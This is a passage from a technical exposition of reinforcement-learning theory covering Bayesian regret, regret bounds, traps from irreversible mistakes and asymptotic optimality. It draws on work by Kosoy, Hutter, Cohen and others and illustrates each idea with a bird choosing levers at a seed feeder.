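**From each environment to the average.** The weights add up to 1, so for any tolerance ε, the first N environments, for some finite N, have all but at most ε/2 of the total weight. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten have more than 99.9%. No regret exceeds 1, so the remaining environments add at most ε/2 to the Bayesian regret. Once γ is above some threshold, the regret in each of the first N environments is below ε/2. Their weighted sum is then also below ε/2, so the Bayesian regret is below ε.

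It follows that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable countable class. If the class is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing regret in every environment, and by the second half of the proof its Bayesian regret also vanishes. The Bayes-optimal policy at each γ has Bayesian regret no higher than this, so its Bayesian regret vanishes too, and by the first half of the proof its regret vanishes in every environment. This holds for any non-dogmatic prior, so in the limit it doesn't matter how low a probability the prior assigns to the true environment.

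Both conditions are necessary. If an environment has a weight of zero, a policy can do arbitrarily badly there without raising its Bayesian regret, as Gelb points out. In an uncountable class, every environment can have a weight of zero. Suppose the prior is uniform over a lever's possible seed probabilities between 0 and 1. Each exact value then has a weight of zero, so a family can fail at a seed probability of exactly 0.5 while its Bayesian regret tends to zero.

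### What the average can hide

At a fixed γ, low Bayesian regret guarantees little about unlikely environments. Suppose a feeder has an easy lever that gives seeds half the time and a new lever that the bird has never tried. The new lever either always gives seeds (prior weight 0.001) or never does (prior weight 0.999), and one try is enough to find out which.

| γ | Policy | Regret if the new lever works | Regret if it doesn't | Bayesian regret |
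|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Never try it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.99 | Try it once | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.9999 | Never try it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9999 | Try it once | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

At γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal policy never pulls the new lever. Its Bayesian regret is only 0.0005, but if the new lever works, the policy's regret is 0.5. This is the highest value the inequality allows, since 0.0005/0.001 = 0.5.

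The bird should try the lever only if its effective horizon is longer than 999 rounds. With a prior weight of one in a million, the horizon would have to be about a million rounds. The theorem still holds, because for any positive weight there is a horizon beyond which exploring is worthwhile. But the length of that horizon depends on the prior, and for a very unlikely environment it may be longer than any that matters in practice.

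Bayes-optimal policies are also hard to compute. Kosoy notes that finding one exactly is intractable even with only a handful of hypotheses, each a small MDP. Posterior sampling takes less computation. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by the current probabilities, and follows the best policy for it for a while. It then updates the probabilities and picks again. In environments where no mistake is permanent, the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling approaches the lowest possible value as γ approaches 1. Theorists therefore prefer to prove results about every policy with low regret instead of only the Bayes-optimal one.

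### Every environment, or the average?

In a countable learnable class, the two standards agree in the limit. They can disagree at a fixed γ, as with the new lever, and in classes that are not learnable. In the discussion of Kosoy's 2018 research programme, a critic argued that an agent should simply do well on average under a good prior. Kosoy defended guarantees for each environment.

The critic mainly argued that the real world contains irreversible dangers, and that no agent can have low regret in every environment where such dangers are possible. Requiring learnability therefore means excluding some of these environments from the class, however plausible they are. An agent that minimises its average loss needs no such exclusion, because for any prior there is a policy that does best. The critic had in mind an agent like Hutter's AIXI.

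The critic also objected to how low-regret algorithms explore. If an agent that uses posterior sampling thinks there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war would be beneficial, it has a 5% chance of starting one each time it samples a hypothesis. A Bayes-optimal agent would weigh that 5% against the 95% chance of catastrophe and not start the war. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably reject the hypothesis before acting on it. To do that, the agent would need to get enough evidence without starting a war, and a regret bound doesn't guarantee that it can.

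Kosoy's argument starts from the original complaint about AIXI, that an agent can do well on average and still do badly in the one environment it is in. If it does well there too, this is just luck according to the theory, but Kosoy thinks a definition of intelligence has to explain the success. General intelligence evolved under a fairly narrow range of conditions, yet it enabled people to solve very different problems, such as landing on the moon. This is easier to understand if intelligence is effective in all or most environments than if it is effective only on average over a very broad collection of them.

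The critic answered that no luck was involved, because animals evolve with many different simple priors and those whose priors suit our world survive. But this assumes that some simple prior does suit our world, and the critic came to agree that this fact needs an explanation that Bayesian theory can't provide.

In the new lever example with γ fixed at 0.99, trying the lever raises the Bayesian regret from 0.0005 to 0.005 but lowers the highest regret in either environment from 0.5 to 0.005. Suppose there are 1,000 birds at 1,000 feeders, and the new lever works at exactly one of them. If no bird tries it, one bird misses 50 meals over an average life of 100 rounds, but the other 999 save half a meal each, almost 500 in total, so the birds are right to leave the lever alone. This calculation means much less if the prior probability of 0.001 is only a designer's guess about a single feeder.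 It is then sensible to give up half a meal to guard against a bad guess. The average is therefore a good standard when the prior is based on real frequencies, but guarantees for each environment are more valuable when it isn't.

However, those guarantees depend on how one divides the possibilities into environments, as Kosoy acknowledged in the same discussion. In the earlier example, exactly one of two levers gives seeds in each round. If a fair coin toss decides which one each time, there is only one environment. Every policy has an expected loss of 1/2 there, so every policy has zero regret. But one can also describe the feeder as following a fixed, unknown list of winning levers, with a prior that treats the entries as independent fair coin tosses. The bird's predictions and expected loss are the same as before, but its average regret is now 1/2, because the best policy for each list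 is never wrong. No observation could show which description is correct. The Bayes-optimal policy is the same under both, but regret depends on which uncertainty one treats as chance and which as ignorance that the agent might overcome.

### Where the prior comes from

Kosoy later stated the standard in terms of Bayesian regret itself, in a comment under Steven Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (2021). Kosoy claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret, relative to "some natural prior", that vanishes as γ approaches 1. This claim constrains how well an algorithm performs but not how it works. For example, Kosoy counts Q-learning among the algorithms that satisfy such a bound, even though it has no explicit prior and only keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state.

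Without the word "natural", the claim would exclude almost nothing. For example, a bird that always steps on Lever 3 has zero Bayesian regret under a prior that is certain Lever 3 is the best. Kosoy believes that deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, also satisfies a bound of this kind, but says nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that building a good prior is most of the problem. Updating the probabilities of a fixed list of hypotheses is straightforward, but to reach human ability, an agent must also invent concepts that are not on the list. Byrnes compares this to playing a video game, because the agent has many possible lines of thought at each point, early hints about which are promising can mislead, and it has to learn from experience which are useful. The agent would therefore need to plan, set itself subgoals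 and monitor its own thinking before it had a prior good enough to average regret over. Byrnes doubts that anyone can prove a regret bound for such a process without first solving the safety problems that the bound was supposed to solve.

This objection also applies to guarantees for each environment, since they need a list of environments too. Kosoy agreed that an agent has to learn which thoughts are worth having and said that a setting called Turing reinforcement learning was an attempt to formalise this. In Kosoy's view, the objection doesn't undermine the approach as a whole, because a regret bound is a condition for an algorithm to meet and doesn't require the algorithm to work by updating a list.

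## How quickly regret falls

A regret bound is a formula that caps expected regret at each γ, usually a constant C multiplied by a power of 1 − γ. It gives a rate, whereas a limit alone guarantees nothing about regret at any particular horizon. The table shows how long the effective horizon must be before such a bound guarantees a regret below 0.01.

| Bound | Horizon needed if C = 1 | Horizon needed if C = 10 |
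|---|---|---|
| C · (1 − γ)^(1/2) | 10⁴ rounds | 10⁶ rounds |
| C · (1 − γ)^(1/3) | 10⁶ rounds | 10⁹ rounds |
| C · (1 − γ)^(1/4) | 10⁸ rounds | 10¹² rounds |

The fourth root is the rate of Kosoy's learner with an advisor. The lower the power, the more a large constant hurts.

No family of policies can guarantee a power better than 1/2 for all bandits. Suppose two levers have mean losses of 0.50 and 0.51, and the effective horizon is 10,000 rounds. Even if the bird tries each lever 5,000 times, chance typically shifts the difference between their average observed losses by about 0.01, as much as the true difference. The bird therefore spends most of its horizon unsure which lever is better. With a horizon 100 times longer, it could tell these two levers apart, but a pair that differed by 0.001 would then be just as hard to distinguish.

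### How much there is to learn

The constant grows with the amount the agent has to learn. The crudest measure of this amount is the number of hypotheses, and Kosoy's first bound for the learner with an advisor grew as a power of that number. But the number of hypotheses doesn't reflect their prior probabilities. If one of a million environments has a prior probability of 0.99, the agent usually has little left to learn.

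In *Entropic Regret I: Deterministic MDPs*, Kosoy uses the entropy of the prior instead, which measures the information the agent lacks. A uniform prior over a million environments has an entropy of about 20 bits, the information in the answers to 20 independent questions that are each equally likely to be answered yes or no. If one environment has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is only 0.28 bits.

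Entropy alone doesn't determine how long learning takes, because the agent can't always take the action that would tell it the most. For example, suppose a bird could face either of two feeders with 1,000 levers each. At the first, exactly one lever gives seeds. At the second, the levers come in ten colours, and for each colour either all the levers give seeds or none do. There are 1,000 possibilities for the first feeder and 1,024 for the second, so a uniform prior has an entropy of about 10 bits in both cases. But the bird needs about 500 tries on average to find seeds at the first feeder, and usually one or two at the second.

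Kosoy's prediction dimension measures this difference for environments without randomness. It is the length of the longest sequence of trials in which no result can be deduced from the earlier ones. For the first feeder it is 999, because after 999 failures the last lever must be the good one. For the second it is 10, one trial for each colour.

Kosoy's bound is for posterior sampling, and its proof links regret to information. If the prediction dimension is d and the agent expects to gain i bits of information in a round, its expected regret in that round is at most 4√(d·i). It can't lose much without learning something, and it can't learn more than the b bits of entropy in the prior. Averaging over all rounds with the discount weights gives

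expected regret, averaged over the prior ≤ 4√(d·b·(1 − γ)).

The bound on regret is about 400√(1 − γ) at the first feeder and 40√(1 − γ) at the second. Both bounds are loose. At the first feeder, the bound guarantees a regret below 0.01 only for horizons above 1.6 billion rounds, but a bird that tries one lever after another gets below 0.01 at a horizon of about 50,000 rounds.

### The cost of a recoverable mistake

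In an MDP, an agent can also get into a bad state and need time to get out. Regret bounds measure that time in several ways, which we can compare on the two-state feeder. Each use of the feeder's stiff lever has a 0.01 probability of loosening it. If the agent goes back to the easy lever, the loosened lever becomes stiff again.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the **diameter** of an MDP. This is the smallest number D such that, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in at most D rounds on average. The two-state feeder has a diameter of 100 because the stiff lever takes an average of 100 rounds to loosen.

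The **bias span** is the largest difference in bias between two starting states under a Blackwell optimal policy, where bias is the total by which losses exceed the long-run average. For the feeder it is 90, the expected extra loss while the stiff lever loosens. If the lever gave seeds half the time while stiff, the span would fall to 40, but the diameter would stay at 100.

With losses between 0 and 1, the span never exceeds the diameter, and it can be finite even when the diameter is infinite. Suppose a new feeder has a paper seal that the bird tears on its first visit. No policy can restore the seal, so the diameter is infinite, but the bird loses at most one meal because of the seal. Such an MDP is weakly communicating, which *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) defines to mean that its states divide into a communicating group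 and a set of states that the agent eventually leaves for good under any fixed rule.

A seal that rarely tears is harder to learn about. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), which studies how many samples an agent needs to find a good policy, gives an example of this kind. Suppose each of A actions tears the seal with probability at most 1/(2An). After n tries of each action, there is at least an even chance that the seal is still intact, in which case the agent has no evidence that a better state exists.

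An MDP's states form a Markov chain under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. The chain's **mixing time** is the number of rounds until the state probabilities hardly depend on the starting state. If the bird always uses the stiff lever, the probability that the lever is still stiff falls below 1/4, a common threshold for mixing, after 138 rounds.

An MDP has many policies and therefore many mixing times. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, point out that authors define an MDP's mixing time in different ways, one of which is the longest mixing time of any policy. This is infinite for the two-state feeder, because a bird that uses the easy lever when the other lever is stiff, and the other lever when it is loose, stays forever in whichever state it started.

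Kosoy objects that a single worst mistake determines the guarantee. If the feeder had another lever that disabled it for 10,000 rounds, the diameter would rise to at least 10,000, even if a bird could easily learn to avoid that lever.

### Bounds for unknown MDPs

Regret here means the agent's total loss over T rounds minus T times the best long-run average loss. For an unknown MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues has regret of at most about DS√(AT). Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than about √(DSAT). These formulas, like those below, leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

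Dividing the bounds on total regret by T gives bounds on the regret per round. For the two-state feeder, with D = 100 and S = A = 2, the upper bound is 283/√T and the lower bound is 20/√T. The upper bound falls below 0.01 after 800 million rounds, and the lower bound after 4 million. If the average regret is at most C/√T for every T, the expected regret with discounting is at most about 0.89 · C · √(1 − γ), plus a term proportional to both the bias span and 1 − γ.

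Later work closed most of this gap and replaced the diameter with the bias span, h. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) surveys the progress. In 2019, Zhang and Ji reached the optimal rate of √(hSAT) with an algorithm that must be given h in advance and takes too much computation to be practical. Boone and Zhang removed both limitations in 2024, but their bound reaches the optimal rate only after h¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ rounds, which is about 4 · 10³⁷ for the two-state feeder.

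Zamir and colleagues reduce this waiting period to h²S³A rounds, or about 130,000 for the feeder. If the algorithm is given h, the period is hS³A rounds, or 1,440. They also prove that some of this difference is unavoidable. Every algorithm that isn't given h has an additional regret term that grows with h², whereas an algorithm that is given h can achieve a term proportional to h.

The algorithm counts how often each action leads to each state and assumes that rarely tried actions may be better than its data suggest. Its regret is also lower when the environment is less random. If an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state and the agent knows the losses, total regret grows only logarithmically with T, so the square-root growth is due to randomness.

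### Learning without resets

In episodic learning, the environment returns to a starting state after a fixed number of rounds. Kosoy's entropy bound for deterministic MDPs falls as (1 − γ)^(1/2) with such resets, but only as (1 − γ)^(1/3) without them.

The cube root comes from a trade-off in how long the agent follows each sampled hypothesis. Suppose it follows each one for n rounds before picking another. The proof treats these n rounds as one large trial, so an effective horizon of H rounds contains only H/n trials, and learning adds about √(n/H) to the regret. With resets, n is the length of an episode. Without resets, the agent may start each new plan in a bad state left by the previous one. Recovering takes a roughly fixed number of rounds, which adds about 1/n to the regret.

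With a horizon of a million rounds and all constants set to 1, the two parts add up to 0.103 for n = 10, 0.02 for n = 100 and 0.1 for n = 10,000. The best n is proportional to H^(1/3), which makes both parts proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/3).

When Kosoy extended this argument to environments with randomness, the rates were even worse. Kosoy then adapted a technique by Osband and Van Roy that follows the errors in individual rounds. Long stretches now hardly slow down learning, so the agent can change plans less often. For classes in which the best long-run loss is the same from every state, the resulting regret, averaged over the prior, is at most a constant times

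τ · L · √((M + 1) · R · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)))

when γ is close enough to 1. The factor τ is the largest bias span in the class, and the other letters stand for dimensions:

- L, the local dimension, is the number of independent directions among the possible next-state distributions for one state and action.
- M, the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, describes how finely one must divide up the class. To approximate every member to within ε takes about (1/ε)^M hypotheses. M is 0 for a finite class.
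- R plays the part of the prediction dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which hypotheses that nearly agree on the earlier pairs can still clearly disagree on the next.

Suppose the bird knows everything about the two-state feeder except the probability that the stiff lever loosens, which is at least 0.01. Then τ = 90, L = 2, M = 1 and R = 1. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. A feeder with a thousand extra states whose rules the bird knew would have the same three dimensions, though its bias span could be larger. To get the better rate, Kosoy gave up the dependence on entropy, so a prior that favours the right hypothesis no longer lowers the bound.

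### The password game

A short description and a small diameter don't guarantee fast learning. Kosoy shows this with a game in which the agent types a password one bit at a time. If all the bits are right, it enters a state with no loss and can stay there. Every round outside that state has a loss of 1. If any bit is wrong, the agent learns only that the password was wrong and has to start again.

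A 20-bit password has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible values. An agent that tries them one by one has to try about half of them on average. Each try takes 20 rounds, so the search takes about 10.5 million rounds on average. No method is faster if all passwords are equally likely. The regret falls below 0.01 only at effective horizons above about a billion rounds.

Yet the game is simple to describe, since a program for it needs only the rules and the 20-bit password. It also has no traps, because an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in at most 39 rounds. The longest case follows a wrong first bit, when the agent must type 19 more bits to finish the attempt and then 20 to enter the password.

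The password game rules out a bound on total regret of the form K^α · D^β · T^δ, with δ below 1, where K is the length of the shortest description of the environment. A measure of information had seemed a natural choice because Russo and Van Roy had shown that regret in bandits grows with the square root of the prior's entropy. But suppose the password has 40 bits, α = β = 1 and δ = 1/2. After T = 2⁴⁰ rounds, or about 1.1 trillion, the agent has tried at most one fortieth of the passwords, so its expected regret is close to 1.1 trillion. With K ≈ 40 and D = 79, the bound would be only about 3.3 billion. Other exponents also fail if the password is long enough, because each extra bit doubles the regret, while the formula grows more slowly.

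The bounds of Jaksch and colleagues still hold in the password game because they depend on the number of states, and the game has one state for every partly typed password. The prediction dimension also reflects the difficulty, since it is about a million for a 20-bit password. Kosoy would prefer a bound that distinguishes structure from random detail, growing only as a power of the information in the rules but exponentially with the information in the password, which an agent can find only by brute force.

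### Regret for a limited time budget

Liu and Su propose γ-regret as a measure for agents with limited time. Their motivating example has two regions joined by a corridor. Suppose the agent earns 1 per round where it starts and 3 per round in the other region, but loses 1 in each of the corridor's 1,000 rounds. Crossing earns more than staying only if the agent has more than 2,000 rounds. If it has 500, it should stay, but comparing it with the best long-run average of 3 per round would give it a regret of 1,000.

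In terms of losses, the γ-regret after T rounds is

[ℓ(0) − V(s₀, γ)] + [ℓ(1) − V(s₁, γ)] + … + [ℓ(T−1) − V(s_(T−1), γ)],

where s_t is the agent's state in round t and V(s, γ) is, as before, the lowest expected discounted average loss from state s. With two regions, an agent that stays put has no γ-regret at γ = 0.99, because crossing isn't worthwhile at that horizon. It becomes worthwhile at effective horizons above about 1,443 rounds. If T is fixed and γ approaches 1, γ-regret approaches the usual regret relative to the long-run average.

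Liu and Su's upper and lower bounds leave a gap. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) closed it, showing that the best possible guarantee is √(SAT/(1 − γ)), up to logarithmic factors. When T is at most S·A, every learner has an expected γ-regret of at least T/20 in some MDP.

γ has a different role here from the one it has in expected regret. In expected regret, it weights the agent's own losses, so the agent has to do its learning within the effective horizon, and the criterion lets γ approach 1. In γ-regret, the agent's losses all count equally up to round T, and γ only determines how far ahead the benchmark looks. It usually stays fixed while T grows. For a two-state feeder at γ = 0.99, the formula gives an average γ-regret of 20/√T, which falls below 0.01 after 4 million rounds, or 40,000 effective horizons. A discounting agent with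 the same γ has only a few hundred rounds that matter.

The benchmark also restarts from each state the agent reaches. A bird that jams the two-lever feeder in round 0 has a γ-regret of 0.7 in that round and none afterwards, because nobody could do better at a jammed feeder. Its expected regret is 0.7 at every γ. Because the benchmark restarts, γ-regret can grow more slowly than T without assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The restart is also a serious weakness when judging whether the agent should have made those mistakes.

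Where recovery is possible, the two uses of γ are connected. Zamir and colleagues show that the usual regret exceeds γ-regret by at most T times the difference between the highest and lowest V(s, γ). They set γ to 1 − 1/T, which keeps this excess below twice the bias span. At that γ, the earlier bound of √(SAT/(1 − γ)) would exceed T and be useless, so they first had to replace 1/(1 − γ) with a term based on the span.

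### Agents with a finite life

Every actual agent stops at some point, so the limit of expected regret doesn't describe it. But expected regret itself is defined at every γ. For a bird with a constant risk of death and a life expectancy of a million rounds, we can calculate expected regret at γ = 0.999999 without taking a limit.

A high regret at a fixed horizon may be unavoidable. With a 20-bit password and this life expectancy, even the best learner has an average regret of about 0.95. A finite agent should therefore be compared with the lowest regret that any policy could achieve in the same situation, which lower bounds estimate. Upper bounds are often too loose to help. For the two-state feeder, the upper bound of 283/√T exceeds 1 until T reaches about 80,000, so it is uninformative before then because average regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

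The objection is strongest for classes with no common rate. The class of password games of every length is countable and learnable, but for any life expectancy, some passwords are so long that the agent will almost certainly die before guessing them. Learnability alone therefore gives a mortal agent very little, but a designer who can limit the length of the password, or the diameter in other environments, can use that limit to derive a guarantee for a particular lifetime.

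## Irreversible mistakes

A learner can satisfy the regret criterion only if the loss from its mistakes becomes negligible as the horizon grows. The loss from a permanent mistake continues for the whole horizon, so it never becomes negligible. The simplest example is a feeder with a red lever and a green lever, where the bird's choice in round 0 determines all later outcomes.

- In environment R, starting with the red lever brings seeds in every round, while starting with the green lever jams the feeder forever.
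- In environment G, the green lever brings seeds in every round and the red lever jams the feeder.

Suppose a policy starts with the red lever with probability p. The history is empty in round 0, so p is the same in both environments. The best policy in each environment has no losses. A bird at a jammed feeder has a loss of 1 in every round, so its L_γ is 1 for every γ. The policy's expected regret is therefore 1 − p in R and p in G. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more for every γ.

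A family of policies can use a different p for each γ, but the two regrets still add up to 1 for each γ, so they can't both tend to zero. Therefore, no class that contains both R and G is learnable. A very short program can simulate either feeder, so the class of all computable environments, for which Hutter designed AIXI, is not learnable. The theorem that extends learnability from finite classes to countable ones doesn't apply, because it requires every finite subset to be learnable.

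In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The jammed feeder is a trap, a state that, once entered, keeps regret above a fixed positive amount however long the horizon. A trap need not be fatal. If pulling a lever permanently lowers the best achievable chance of seeds from 0.9 to 0.8, pulling it early adds about 0.1 to a patient bird's regret.

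A trap doesn't always make a class unlearnable. If the red lever jams the feeder in every environment of the class, the designer can choose policies that avoid it. The bird can also learn to avoid the trap if something harmless reveals it, such as a creak when the bird lands near the bad lever. The proof requires two environments that look the same until the bird has to choose, and in which opposite choices are fatal.

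### Ranking policies when nothing is learnable

No family of policies learns the class of all computable environments, so learnability can't distinguish good families from bad ones for that class. For example, a bird that studies a feeder for clues before touching it and a bird that steps on levers at random both fail the criterion.

Bayesian regret still ranks policies. Suppose the prior gives R a probability of 0.9 and G a probability of 0.1. A bird that starts with the red lever with probability p has a Bayesian regret of 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.8p. This is 0.1 if it always starts with red, 0.5 if it tosses a coin, and 0.9 if it always starts with green.

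But the lowest achievable value is 0.1 at every γ, so even the Bayes-optimal policy doesn't learn the class. Its regret is 0 in R and 1 in G. The ranking also depends on the prior at every horizon, and swapping the two probabilities would reverse it. In a learnable countable class, by contrast, any prior that gives every environment positive weight leads to vanishing regret.

A designer who doesn't trust the prior could minimise the larger of the two regrets instead. This leads to the coin toss, which jams the feeder half the time in either environment.

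### Fear of untested actions

A Bayes-optimal agent may never test an action it suspects is fatal. Suppose a bird knows a lever that gives seeds half the time. A new lever jams the feeder forever with probability 0.2, and otherwise gives seeds 60% of the time. If the bird switches to the new lever, its expected loss is 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.5 if it stays, so it should stay whatever the value of γ.

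In the earlier example of a harmless new lever, a failed test wasted one round, so a patient enough bird always ran the test. Here a failed test increases the loss by 0.5 at every γ, so patience makes no difference. The bird never tries the lever, so it gets no evidence, and the probability of a jam remains 0.2. If the lever is safe, the bird's regret is 0.1.

This caution is sensible if the probability of 0.2 is well founded, but a bad prior can make it absurd. Suppose the three-lever feeder has seed probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and the bird assigns probability 0.7 to the hypothesis that using any lever except Lever 3 jams the feeder. Switching from Lever 3 then has an expected loss of at least 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.73, while staying has a loss of 0.7, so the bird stays. If nothing can jam the feeder, the bird's regret is 0.6 at every γ, even though it assigned probability 0.3 to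 the truth.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) recount a general result of this kind in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. A bad enough prior can make a Bayesian agent follow any policy, however poor, as long as that policy brings some reward. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) note in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that Bayesian agents can fail to become optimal even in a finite class of deterministic environments that all have positive prior weight, and they propose optimism as a remedy. But a bird that acts on its most favourable hypothesis would step on the new lever, and one in five such birds would jam its feeder.

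There is still a good case for limited optimism. An agent with a broad prior can probably find some hypothesis under which any given action, including doing nothing, is fatal. If it refused every action with the slightest risk, it would have none left. Kosoy's 2019 algorithm therefore ignores hypotheses once they become improbable enough, which lets the agent take calculated risks.

Kosoy is also fairly hopeful about finding the knowledge an agent needs to avoid traps. If people can do a task, they already have this knowledge, although much of it may be intuitive and hard to write down. The remaining problem is to pass it on to the agent.

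### Assuming that every mistake is recoverable

The usual response is to exclude traps from the hypothesis class, for example by requiring environments to be communicating. This makes regret bounds possible, but it also excludes environments where death or breakage can happen. As Plaut and colleagues point out, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Kosoy gives controlling an expensive spacecraft and performing surgery as examples of tasks that this assumption rules out.

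An algorithm designed under this assumption can be dangerous where the assumption is false. The bird that explores in rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on, taking the levers in turn, learns every bandit. But if one of its three levers jams the feeder, the bird will have used that lever by round 9. Kosoy notes that algorithms with vanishing regret in sufficiently general trap-free classes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

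*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) compares the assumption that all mistakes are recoverable with the common assumption that measurement errors follow a bell curve. An algorithm often does only slightly worse when the bell-curve assumption is slightly wrong. But an algorithm that assumes all mistakes are recoverable may fail completely, because that assumption excludes the failures that matter most.

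Other agents' memories can make a mistake permanent even without physical damage. For example, a player who defects to see what happens falls into a trap if the opponent never cooperates again after a single defection.

### Episodic regret

Another response is to divide time into episodes. In the simplest version, the environment resets after each episode, so no damage outlasts the episode in which it occurs. This suits games of Go and training in a simulator, but it assumes away the problem for an agent that lives only once.

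The other version changes the benchmark instead of the environment. For each episode, it measures how much better the best policy would have done from the state where the agent began that episode, so if the agent has already entered a trap, the benchmark starts in the trap too.

Suppose a bird jams a feeder whose levers have mean losses of 0.3 and 0.5 in round 0, then lives through 100 episodes of 100 rounds each. Its regret is 70 in the first episode and zero in the other 99, because no policy could do better at a jammed feeder. Its episodic regret is therefore only 0.007 per round, even though it loses 0.7 more per round than a bird that used the better lever from the start.

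The γ-regret of Liu and Su forgives the bird in the same way.

### Asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality follows a single agent as it ages, with fixed discount weights, instead of comparing agents with larger and larger γ. After each history, one compares the agent's expected discounted loss from then on with the lowest that any policy could achieve from the same history. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions:

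- A policy is **strongly asymptotically optimal** in a class if this difference tends to zero in every environment of the class.
- It is **weakly asymptotically optimal** if the running average of the difference tends to zero, which allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

The comparison starts from the agent's present history, so earlier mistakes don't count against the agent. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as optimal even if it deliberately enters a "hell" it can't escape. The bird that jams its feeder in round 0 meets the strong standard at that feeder from round 1.

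However, vanishing regret does not imply strong asymptotic optimality. Suppose two levers have mean losses of 0.5 and 0.3, and a bird uses the worse one in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one in all other rounds. Its expected regret vanishes as γ approaches 1. But it is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because at γ = 0.99 its expected loss at each of those rounds is at least 0.002 above the best achievable.

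Lattimore and Hutter show that if the discount weights are computable, no policy without random choices can meet even this lenient standard, strong asymptotic optimality, in every deterministic computable environment. With γ = 0.99, the argument goes as follows.

1. Take a feeder where one lever has a loss of 0.5 in every round and the other a loss of 1. A run of 29 rounds on the worse lever adds about 0.126 to the discounted loss measured from the start of the run. A strongly asymptotically optimal bird must therefore stop making such runs after some round N.
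2. Now take a feeder that is identical except that, after round N, a run of 29 rounds on the worse lever unlocks it, and it then has no loss for as long as the bird keeps using it. The bird never makes such a run, so it sees the same results as before and never finds out.
3. Its discounted loss stays at 0.5 or more, while a bird that unlocks the lever has about 0.253. The difference doesn't tend to zero.

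Weakly asymptotically optimal policies exist for a constant γ, but no deterministic program can follow one, because another program could calculate its next action and create an environment that penalizes that action. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) in round k, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Even weak optimality then becomes impossible, because testing whether a long run of bad rounds leads to better ones takes up a fixed share of the agent's life.

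Agents can achieve more by making random choices. Leike and colleagues prove that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal on average in any countable class, meaning that the expected difference from the best achievable loss tends to zero. In their version, the agent samples a new environment once per effective horizon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) go further in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, with an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including random ones, if its effective horizon is bounded.

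### When forgiveness is harmless

Leike and colleagues identify a condition, recoverability, under which asymptotic optimality leads to low regret from the start. The condition compares an agent that always follows the best policy with one that behaves as badly as possible until round t and then follows the best policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected discounted losses from round t onwards tends to zero as t grows.

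The theorem also requires positive discount weights that never increase, and an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. When all the conditions hold and the agent is asymptotically optimal on average, its total undiscounted regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

With a constant γ, recoverability is a very strong condition. In the two-state feeder with γ = 0.999, after many rounds, a bird that has persevered with the stiff lever has almost certainly loosened it and faces a discounted loss of 0.1. A bird that has always used the easy lever faces a loss of 0.182. This difference doesn't shrink with age, so the feeder is not recoverable at this γ, even though the bird can loosen the lever at any time. The difference vanishes if the horizon grows as the bird ages, or if γ goes to 1, as in the regret criterion.

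Without recoverability, even the best policy for the discounted problem can do badly in the long run. Suppose a bird can either use a lever that gives seeds for 120 rounds and then jams the feeder forever, or take a constant loss of 0.3 per round. At γ = 0.99, the jamming lever has an L_γ of 0.99¹²⁰, or 0.2994, which is just below 0.3, so a bird that minimises L_γ should use it. From round 120 onwards, the bird loses 0.7 more per round than it would have with the alternative.

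### The danger of exploring everything

An agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal may be certain to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can't exclude any computable environment, every event it could cause either happens with probability 1 or eventually becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has recognisable opportunities to destroy itself.

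The theorem assumes that the agent's expected discounted loss doesn't get arbitrarily close to zero in the true environment. Suppose the agent tries some plan 50 times and then never tries it again. Some computable environment would have given the same results up to that point but removes all losses forever after the 51st try. The agent fails in that environment, so it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising.

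If each attempt at a plan carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the probability of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue. A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them, as a boy, wondered whether he could fly if he jumped off something high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. The boy thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out forever.

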